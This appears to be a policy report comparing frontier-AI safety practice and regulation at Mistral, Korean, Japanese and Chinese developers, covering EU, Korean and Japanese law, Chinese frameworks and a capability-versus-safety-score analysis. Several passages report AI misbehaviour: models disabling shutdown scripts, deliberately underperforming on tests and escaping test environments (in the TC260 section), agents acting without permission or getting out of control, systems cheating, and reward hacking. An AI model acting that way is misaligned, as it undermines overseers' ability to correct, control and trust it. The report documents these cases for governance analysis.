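| Model | Released | Active parameters | Data needed to reach 10²⁵ operations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
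| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 14 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | 41 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 49 billion | 34 trillion tokens |
| Kolibri (Aleph Alpha) | October 2026 | 3.46 billion | 480 trillion tokens |

Developers of large models usually train on between 10 and 40 trillion tokens, so Kolibri is almost certainly far below the threshold. Mistral's models are much closer to it.

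A second estimate for Large 4 comes from the hardware. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors over roughly two months. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If Mistral achieved a third of that speed, which would be typical, the total was about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The total would be below 10²⁵ only if the processors averaged less than about a fifth of their rated speed. Large 4 is therefore probably covered, although Mistral does not seem to have published the total or the model's legal classification.

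Mistral probably doesn't consider Mistral Large 3 subject to the systemic-risk rules, since it classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. Outsiders can't easily verify such classifications because Mistral has often not disclosed how much computation it used for training, as Stanford CRFM found with Mistral Medium 3. Mistral Large 2 may well have exceeded the threshold, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

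Mistral could also fall outside the strict rules again. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold and focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. Such a rule might not cover Large 4, which trails the best American models.

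### Whether Mistral has to publish a framework

A signatory with a covered model must approve its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, so if the preview counts as a market release, the company had to approve its framework by 22 September.

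A signatory need publish only a summary of it, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Even the summary is not required if all the signatory's models are "similarly safe or safer" compared with suitable reference models. CSET regrets this because it leaves outsiders little to examine. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), praised the code for making companies publish summaries, but that overstates what the final text requires.

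Mistral might try to use the exemption. Some Chinese open-weight models have slightly higher cyber scores, which would help its case. But Large 4 beat every other model on one cyber test, and Mistral would also need to show comparable safety for weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

The lack of a public framework is therefore poor evidence that Mistral has none now. It was better evidence in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting material for its index. If Large 3 was below the threshold, EU law did not yet require Mistral to have a framework, and Mistral had shown no sign of writing one voluntarily.

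### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover below €500 million therefore faces a fine of at most €15 million, and a developer that has just raised €3 billion could afford that. Losing access to the European market would hurt Mistral much more, because governments and large companies in Europe are central to its business.

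The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions on their duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, they also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not name the developers that received requests, but said some received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Mistral did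 not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received one.

More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request gets another, and after that the Commission can fine it.

Since then, public pressure has fallen mainly on American developers. After OpenAI's agents got out of control that summer, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed (Uuk 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these rules. A recall would do little about Large 4,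 because people have already downloaded its weights.

An open letter from CeSIA and two other civil-society groups identified a further weakness, which is that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including how much computation they used. The groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check such claims. Mistral's case supports their argument, since whether Large 4 is covered depends on a number the company has not published.

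### Mistral's campaign against rules for models

Mistral had tried to keep most of these duties out of the Act. During the 2023 negotiations, Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, argued to officials that the law should regulate applications instead of models. Aleph Alpha made a similar argument in Germany. That November, the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding rules for models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties.

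Mensch argued that if the maker of a medical chatbot has to prove its product is safe, it will look for a model it can control, and model developers will compete to offer one. He also warned that heavy duties on models would favour large companies, which can more easily afford the lawyers and paperwork. Both points are reasonable for ordinary products, but they do not address the case where someone downloads a model to plan an attack, because there is then no application maker who has to prove safety to a regulator.

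The final law, agreed in December 2023, kept binding duties for developers of models with systemic risk and exempted developers of other open models from some documentation requirements. Two months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because Mistral had argued that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American technology companies.

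In July 2025, Mensch was one of 46 chief executives who asked the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. Mistral supported the Code of Practice the same month. These positions are compatible, since a company can want a law postponed and still choose the easiest way to comply with it. Together they suggest that any framework Mistral has written for the AI Office was prompted more by legal pressure than by its leaders' worries about catastrophe.

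### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act does not list particular dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control, that every company must consider.

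The government's decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The system must also use highly advanced technology and pose a serious and widespread risk to life, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met all the conditions.

Korean developers remain far below the Korean threshold of 10²⁶ operations. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the same rule of thumb LG would have needed to train it on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than ten times the usual amount. Even Mistral Large 4, which probably exceeds the European threshold, would reach only about a sixth of the Korean one.

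The penalties are small as well. If a company breaks the safety duty, the ministry can order it to comply and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to prepare.

The parts of the act that do apply to Korean companies concern services. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Those that offer AI for high-impact uses such as medical care, hiring or loan decisions need a risk-management plan, human oversight and a way to explain important results. These rules fit the service-based approach of Naver's new framework. As far as is known, the act does not currently require Naver or LG to test whether a model could help make a weapon.

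### Japan's law and the Hiroshima reports

Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it, and its parliament passed a law on AI research and use in May 2025. The law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national plan. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law has no fines and no computation threshold. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud or make a weapon can still face prosecution under other laws.

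Sakana AI can therefore develop self-improving systems without giving the government a safety plan. Japanese officials still have informal influence, because companies often follow government guidance and some, including Sakana, work for ministries. The government could ask for safety testing in its contracts, but the 2025 law does not require it to do so.

The other Japanese instrument is the Hiroshima process, which Japan began during its G7 presidency in 2023. Under its voluntary code of conduct, developers should consider severe risks, including help with weapons, offensive cyber abilities and models that copy themselves. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report publicly to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, by answering questions about their testing, security, governance, research and labelling of AI content. The OECD publishes the answers without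 checking their accuracy.

Twenty organisations filed in the first round, in April 2025. They included NTT, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI and Rakuten from Japan, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft from the United States. None of the five developers in this comparison filed in that round. The high Japanese turnout suggests that a government can get companies to report without a legal threat. But a company can answer every question accurately while describing little more than content filters and staff training, so filing a report is weak evidence of work on severe risks.

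| | European Union | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for severe-risk duties | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | None |
| Domestic developers probably covered | Mistral | None | None |
| Dangers companies must always assess | Four, under the Code of Practice | No fixed list | None |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 30 million won | None |
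| Fines possible from | August 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | Never |

### The Korean and Japanese safety institutes

Both countries also have a government institute that tests AI or explains how to test it. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, together with a consortium of companies, universities and research bodies that includes Naver and LG AI Research. The AI Basic Act later gave the institute a legal basis.

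The institute's tests of offensive cyber abilities are closer to frontier-safety practice than anything the Korean act requires of companies. But the institute depends on cooperation, and by August 2026 it had not tested any model before release. If its staff found that a new model from Naver or LG could help an attacker, they could warn the company and the ministry but could not block the release.

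Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, mostly advises others on how to test. Its evaluation guide covers ten subjects, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and high-risk uses. It has also published a red-teaming guide and a free evaluation tool. In October 2025 it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on evaluation methods. Both institutes took part in the international exercise that tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity. A Japanese developer could use this material to find many faults in a chatbot, but would need more specialised tests to learn whether a system could escape its controls or help make a pathogen.

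### Effects on the companies so far

The law's clearest effects are on transparency and labelling. Mistral had long refused to discuss its training data, but the Act requires a public summary. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), which assesses one such summary, notes that Mistral last updated the summary on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. The European Commission says Mistral and Aleph Alpha have also signed a code on marking AI-generated content. The Commission's marking rules took effect in August 2026. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no watermarking at Mistral.

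The evidence on severe risks is more ambiguous. Under the Code of Practice, companies should give qualified outsiders access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards. Mistral gave its partners and state authorities such a version of Large 4 before releasing the weights. This suggests that the law may have influenced the testing. But the code defines independent evaluators as those who don't depend financially or operationally on the developer, and some of Mistral's partners may not qualify. Mistral also had a commercial reason to show cybersecurity companies the model, because it wants to sell it to them.

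LG had no legal duty to test for severe misuse, yet it published test results on weapons requests in July 2026. Mistral, based in the region with the strictest law, had published nothing comparable by then. This suggests that law had little effect on such testing before enforcement began, and that law alone doesn't explain what companies do. The evidence is weak, though, because the EU's duties probably didn't apply to Mistral's newest models until Large 4.

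The European rules also have some links to effective altruism. Papadatos, who gave feedback on the code, works at SaferAI, which has received money from Jaan Tallinn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, was the first executive director of a Cambridge centre on existential risk that Tallinn co-founded. But more than a thousand people and organisations contributed to the code, and elected governments passed the Act. People close to the movement may have helped to write the requirement to assess loss of control, but if Mistral now does so, it would be because EU law requires it.

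## Safety practice at Chinese developers, compared

China regulates AI services more tightly than South Korea or Japan, but its binding rules mostly concern what a product shows its users. It leaves severe risks largely to voluntary promises, technical standards and a few specialist organisations. When the Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in mid-2026, none had published its own safety framework. Z.ai has since delayed releasing a model's weights for safety tests and helped write guidance on open-weight releases, and in some respects it now does more than Mistral.

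### Binding rules on services

Chinese AI policy ranges from binding regulations to voluntary standards, as Ng explains in *AI Policy in China*. The binding regulations apply mainly to services. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in China, it generally has to test the model and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. A substantial part of the required testing is based on Communist Party definitions of safety, according to Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26*. A model can therefore fail for giving a politically unacceptable answer, even if the answer could not help anyone cause harm.

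Other recent rules also concern users. A regulation on AI companions requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted in 2025. Legislators later added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but *AI Safety in China #23* found that the change placed no new binding duties on developers.

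The rules affect how companies think about safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese laboratories generally treat it as a matter of compliance. The Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the same attitude, writing that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI. A company that works this way will employ people who can filter answers and prepare a filing, but until the government asks, it has little reason to hire someone to test whether a model could help make a pathogen.

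### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control increasingly often since 2024. In September 2024, TC260, a standards committee guided by the CAC, published an AI safety framework with an explicit loss-of-control scenario. Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The framework's 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

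TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, treats part of the danger as already present. The committee describes models that disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, models that deliberately did worse on tests, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. Naver had dropped loss of control from its own framework two months earlier.

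President Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She was not sure that Chinese leaders share the worries of safety researchers abroad, because in Chinese policy "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

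Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control of AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

TC260's frameworks do not bind companies, but they still matter. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the second version might preview technical standards and possibly regulation. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said of the third version that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, so companies have reason to follow it. He was speaking in a broadcast interview, republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The CAC has relied on these yearly updates and has not rushed to write new binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

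Some official guidance has become more specific. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. A state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, told DigiChina that Xi's speech would most likely lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. If so, Chinese companies may start testing for severe risks because the state requires it, as Mistral may now be doing under EU law.

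By mid-2026, after two years of official warnings, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had no safety frameworks. Government warnings evidently influence companies less than a legal duty does, even in a country whose companies pay close attention to what officials want.

### Promises at home and abroad

In December 2024 an industry alliance persuaded Chinese developers to sign voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen companies have signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, according to China Daily. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the commitments with those made in Seoul, and the two sets overlap on matters such as red-teaming. Signatories reaffirmed the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* pointed out that DeepSeek was not among them.

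The second round took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as China's self-declared counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

Z.ai was also among the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments. According to AI Frontiers, neither Mistral nor any of these Chinese companies had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025.

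### The Shanghai framework

Much of China's published work on severe risks comes from organisations other than these three companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. For instance, if the red line were an AI-run attack that shut down a power grid, the yellow line might be a successful break-in on a realistic simulated network.

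The laboratory then tested leading models in seven risk areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none had crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research and development. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder cyber scenarios and a method in which one AI attacks a system while another repairs it. The second version of the framework followed in July 2026, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

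Concordia AI also runs its own tests. In May 2026 it announced that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to a headline listed in its *AI Safety in China*.

These are real dangerous-capability evaluations, but they are not the companies' own practice. A laboratory can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's help, and the developer doesn't have to act on the result. The tests show that Chinese companies, like Mistral, could find local specialists in severe risks, so a lack of local expertise does not explain why they have done so little.

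### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai has changed more than the other two Chinese companies since the index. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find software vulnerabilities. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model trailed both on a test of building working attacks.

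Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

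Mistral followed much the same procedure with Large 4 two months later. Z.ai attributed the delay to dual-use risk (the chance that a useful ability will also help attackers), whereas Mistral had set its release date in advance.

### Z.ai's guidance on open weights

In November 2026 Z.ai went further than Mistral has. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a developer should decide whether to publish a model's weights. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai and the other five at Concordia AI.

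They argue mainly that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer loses control over users and safeguards. Developers should therefore assess the most dangerous version that someone could make from the weights. They can do this by attacking their own model, for example by retraining it on harmful material and then testing its abilities.

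The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone alters the model | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable with further measures | Releases in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

The zone also depends on how well society can defend itself. For example, a model that could help a criminal break into hospital networks if its refusals were removed might belong in the yellow zone while hospitals repair the relevant flaws, and in the green zone once they have finished. Tse and colleagues also ask how much a release adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

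The guidance does not list loss of control among its risks. Tse and colleagues explain that they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. A critic could answer that nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But Tse and colleagues give a reason, which Naver did not, and they adopt the Shanghai framework's red lines, one of which covers loss of control.

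The guidance gives general advice to developers and is not a safety framework for Z.ai. It does not commit the company to following the advice, name the people who decide, or state what test result would put a GLM model in the red zone, so it does not obviously fulfil Z.ai's promise in Seoul. Specialist organisations supplied much of the expertise for both this guidance (Concordia AI) and G42's framework (SaferAI).

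Less is public about Z.ai's internal practices. After reading its survey answers, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with some measures against threats from models that its own staff use, and with safety research built into its products. The institute found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel. In the previous edition of its assessment, the institute noted that Z.ai was sharing more than before about its risk evaluations, so the company seems to have been opening up for at least a year.

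### Disclosures by Alibaba and DeepSeek

The Future of Life Institute found Alibaba more open than its peers about misalignment in its models. Reviewers thought the company had properly handled one incident in which an agent acted without permission. Alibaba has safety staff both in the team that builds its Qwen models and in its wider security department.

Alibaba had disclosed problems it came across, which is useful, but had not shown that it looks for them systematically before a release. Sakana AI has a similar record. It has given candid accounts of systems that cheated, but it has no rule for when to stop.

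Alibaba Cloud staff also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, thresholds fixed in advance and a way to shut the system down. It does not represent the views of its contributors' employers, so it does not bind Alibaba, just as the Paris Call does not bind Mistral.

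DeepSeek's fullest safety disclosure is probably its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on tests of harmful answers and judged its built-in safety moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tse and colleagues cite the paper's more serious point that R1's better reasoning makes a harmful plan more practical if someone gets past its safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards.

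DeepSeek thus described the main danger of its own way of releasing models, but published the weights anyway. Its work on reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, is a newer sign of interest in control. Concordia AI featured this work in October 2026.

### Seven developers side by side

In the table, "absent" means that a company or an outside grader has established that something does not exist. "Not found" means only that there is no known public evidence of it, so the company may be doing the work privately.

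| | Mistral | Naver | LG | Sakana AI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Absent in June 2026; not found since | Yes, without loss of control since July 2026 | Not found | Not found | Absent in June 2026; general guidance since | Absent in June 2026 | Absent in June 2026 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Cyber scores; weapons tests not found | Not found | Not found; tests of refusals only | Not found | Cyber scores; weapons tests not found | Not found | Not found |
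| Research on severe risks | Not found | Not found; much on bias | Not found; list of harms includes severe risks | Some, within papers on self-improvement | Little; helped write release guidance | A few papers | Little; work on reward hacking |
| Main safeguards | Refusals; restricted preview of Large 4 | Red team; review of each service | Refusals; ethics assessment of each project | Isolation and change records in some experiments | Refusals; staged release of GLM-5.3 | Checks by model and security teams | Refusals; measures against reward hacking |
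| Safety staff | Not found | AI Safety Center, under a board committee | Task force | Research group, still hiring in November 2026 | Team of ten or more | Two teams | Not found |
| Leaders on severe risk | Dismissive of catastrophe; signed the Paris Call | Not found since the 2024 framework | Not found | Admit that systems cheat; stress benefits | Defer to government; cited dual-use risk | Defer to government | Defer to government |
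| Role of the state | Binding duties on severe risks, probably since Large 4 | Binding rules on services | Binding rules on services; state computing support | No binding duties on severe risks; ministries are customers | Filing and content rules; voluntary guidance on severe risks | Same as Z.ai | Same as Z.ai |

The similarities are strongest in the first three rows. Of the seven developers, only Naver has published its own framework, and none has published a test of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the safety work at all seven concerns harmful answers, bias, legal compliance or service reliability.

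Some European and Korean developers also resemble Chinese ones in releasing open weights. Mistral and LG have published the weights of leading models, as have Z.ai and DeepSeek, while Naver keeps its largest models closed. Of the four that publish weights, only Z.ai has helped to write down when a developer should refuse to publish them.

The Chinese state directs safety work more than the Korean or Japanese state does. It decides much of what companies test before a launch, and through TC260 it tells them which future dangers to consider. But the EU now has the stronger law on severe risks, because Chinese companies can ignore the passages on loss of control in TC260's framework without breaking any law.

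Leaders' public statements also differ. The institute found little engagement with existential risk at the Chinese companies, but it singled out Mistral's leaders for dismissing it. Chinese executives may privately agree with Mistral's Arthur Mensch, but they would have more to lose by saying this publicly after Xi's speech, so their silence is weak evidence that they are more concerned.

Naver has a named safety centre and leaves the final decisions to a committee of its board. The institute found no comparable arrangement at Mistral, Z.ai or DeepSeek.

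### Which companies resemble the Chinese ones

If the effective-altruist explanation is right, developers with few ties to the movement should resemble Chinese ones. Mistral fits this prediction well, as its record is closest to Z.ai's. By November 2026 Z.ai had the better record of the two, because it had helped to publish a method for judging open-weight releases. Mistral's advantage is that it probably now has a legal duty to give EU officials a safety framework.

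LG has no published framework and relies on tests of refusals, as the Chinese companies largely do. But it has reported results on weapons-related requests, and its own list of harms includes self-replication and escape from human oversight. China's best-known list of such dangers came from a state-backed institution rather than a company.

Naver tests for similar things to the Chinese companies, but unlike them, it kept the promise it made in Seoul. How much that difference matters depends on which version of Naver's framework one judges. None of the three Chinese companies had an equivalent to the 2024 version, but its replacement would fit alongside Chinese rules on services.

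Sakana AI is the hardest to compare with the three Chinese companies. None of them is known to have a laboratory devoted to self-improving AI, and none has published as much about its own systems evading limits. Sakana has thought more about loss of control than they have, but its research also makes the problem more urgent.

China is also an imperfect example of a place without effective altruism. Concordia AI held a workshop on its open-weight guidance with FAR.AI, a safety research group from Berkeley. The contributors to the World Internet Conference report include staff of Alibaba Cloud and two staff members of SaferAI, which has received money from Jaan Tallinn. These links are slight and run through specialist organisations rather than company staff. But they involve some of the Chinese documents that come closest to Western frontier-safety practice, so those documents cannot show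 that Chinese developers arrived at the ideas independently.

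## Other explanations: size, distance from the frontier and open weights

Mistral differs from Anthropic in more than its distance from effective altruism. Its models are weaker, it has less money, it publishes model weights, and it sells sovereign AI to companies and governments. Any of these differences could produce a thin safety record on its own. Because they occur together, a record that fits one explanation also fits the others, a problem statisticians call confounding.

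Distance from the frontier is the best supported of these explanations. In mid-2026 the companies with better models generally had better safety grades, and Mistral came last on both. But Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had models of about equal ability and very different safety records, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

### How each difference could lead to a thin record

A company whose model is less capable than those already available can argue, as Aleph Alpha could, that releasing it adds little danger. Its staff are also less likely to have seen one of their own models do something alarming.

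A company's size matters most for expensive safety work. A framework costs little to write, but a trial comparing how novices perform laboratory tasks with and without a model's help needs specialists, volunteers and months of work. A small company may also be unable to afford a delayed release.

The main safeguard available to a company that publishes weights is to withhold a model, which would undermine its business. Buyers of sovereign AI also have little reason to ask about severe risks. Regulation is another possible explanation, although EU law probably had little effect on Mistral's practice before August 2026.

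### Capability and safety grades

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. The table uses each company's best-scoring model released before 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a company 14 points behind the leader is roughly 12 months behind.

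| Company | Safety score (rank) | ECI (rank) | Months behind the leader (estimate) | Largest training run with an estimate (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 158.3 (2) | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 161.3 (1) | 0 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 155.1 (3) | 5 | None for Gemini |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 154.6 (4) | 6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (5) | 150.7 (7) | 9 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
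| Alibaba | 0.87 (6) | 153.2 (6) | 7 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI | 0.65 (7) | 154.3 (5) | 6 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (8) | 149.7 (8) | 10 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral | 0.33 (9) | 135.3 (9) | 22 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For *n* companies, it equals 1 − 6*S* ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks.

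Five of the nine companies have the same rank on both measures. Anthropic and OpenAI each differ by one place, and Z.ai and xAI by two, so *S* is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. The correlation is therefore 1 − 60 ÷ 720, or about 0.92. Fewer than one in a thousand random orderings would match the safety ranking this closely.

That figure is less precise than it looks because the index barely separates the companies in the middle. xAI's Grok 4.20 scores 154.3, with an uncertainty range of 148.8 to 161.3. The correlation would fall to 0.80 if xAI belonged in third place, and rise to 0.95 if the table used the newer Grok 4.3, which scored lower.

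The correlation with safety scores is weaker for ratings on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on pairs of answers. Stanford HAI (2026) listed ratings for six of the nine companies in March 2026. Across those six, the correlation is 0.60, compared with 0.89 for the ECI. xAI had the second-highest Arena rating, eight points behind Anthropic and ahead of Google and OpenAI.

Mistral's score also needs care, because the model in the table dates from May 2025. At release, it roughly matched models OpenAI had released eight months earlier. That lag was close to the average for Chinese models, which Epoch AI estimates trail American ones by seven months. A newer Mistral model would probably score higher on the ECI, but it would not change Mistral's place. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Mistral Medium 3.5* gives Mistral's 2026 model 15 points and DeepSeek's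 smaller model 35 on a different index. Mistral Large 4 reached 26, according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka.

The correlation can't show what causes what. The three companies with the clearest ties to effective altruism also hold the first three places on both measures, so those ties would predict much of the same ordering. Without those three, the correlation falls to 0.77. About one in twenty random orderings of the remaining six companies would give a correlation at least that high, so this is only moderate evidence that capability matters among companies with weaker ties.

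Nine cases are too few to separate causes that overlap this much. The companies also copy each other's frameworks, hire from one another and face the same laws, so they amount to fewer than nine independent cases.

### Money, computing power and staff

Computing power predicts safety scores less well than capability does. Across the eight companies with an estimate, its rank correlation with safety scores is 0.29. Epoch AI's largest estimate is for xAI, which got a failing grade, and its estimate for Mistral Large 2 is about twice its estimate for DeepSeek's flagship. The estimates are patchy, though. The one for Anthropic covers a model from February 2025, and Epoch AI calls the one for xAI speculative.

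Mistral's budget is small by American standards, but a company that has just raised €3 billion could pay for a safety framework and basic tests of whether its models can help build weapons. Lack of money might explain why Mistral does less than OpenAI, but not why it has published no capability threshold.

Headcounts are hard to compare because Google, Meta and Alibaba employ most of their people in other businesses, so the clearest evidence comes from small companies. Magic, which builds coding models, had about two dozen employees when it published its AGI Readiness Policy in the summer of 2024. It was not among the 16 companies that had promised a framework in Seoul that May.

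According to METR, Magic's policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that replicate themselves and, potentially, help with biological weapons. Magic promised to develop detailed dangerous-capability evaluations before it deployed a frontier coding model. The policy has seven of the nine elements that METR looks for, two more than Naver's. SaferAI gave it only 11%, and promising to develop tests takes far fewer resources than developing them. Still, Magic specified which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, though it is far smaller than Mistral.

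Magic is a less useful test of effective-altruist influence. There is no good public evidence on how many of its staff have ties to the movement, but it works in the Bay Area, where METR had introduced the idea of such policies only a year earlier. Magic may have written its policy because its founders were worried, because people nearby encouraged them, or because investors and recruits had begun to expect one.

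### Open weights and business customers

Open weights and distance from the frontier are hard to separate as explanations. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A company that publishes its weights is therefore usually behind the frontier as well.

Some companies have nevertheless combined open weights with work on severe risks. Meta published its safety framework while its main models were open, and Nvidia, which also publishes weights, has a framework too. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result. Mistral could test its own open models in the same way.

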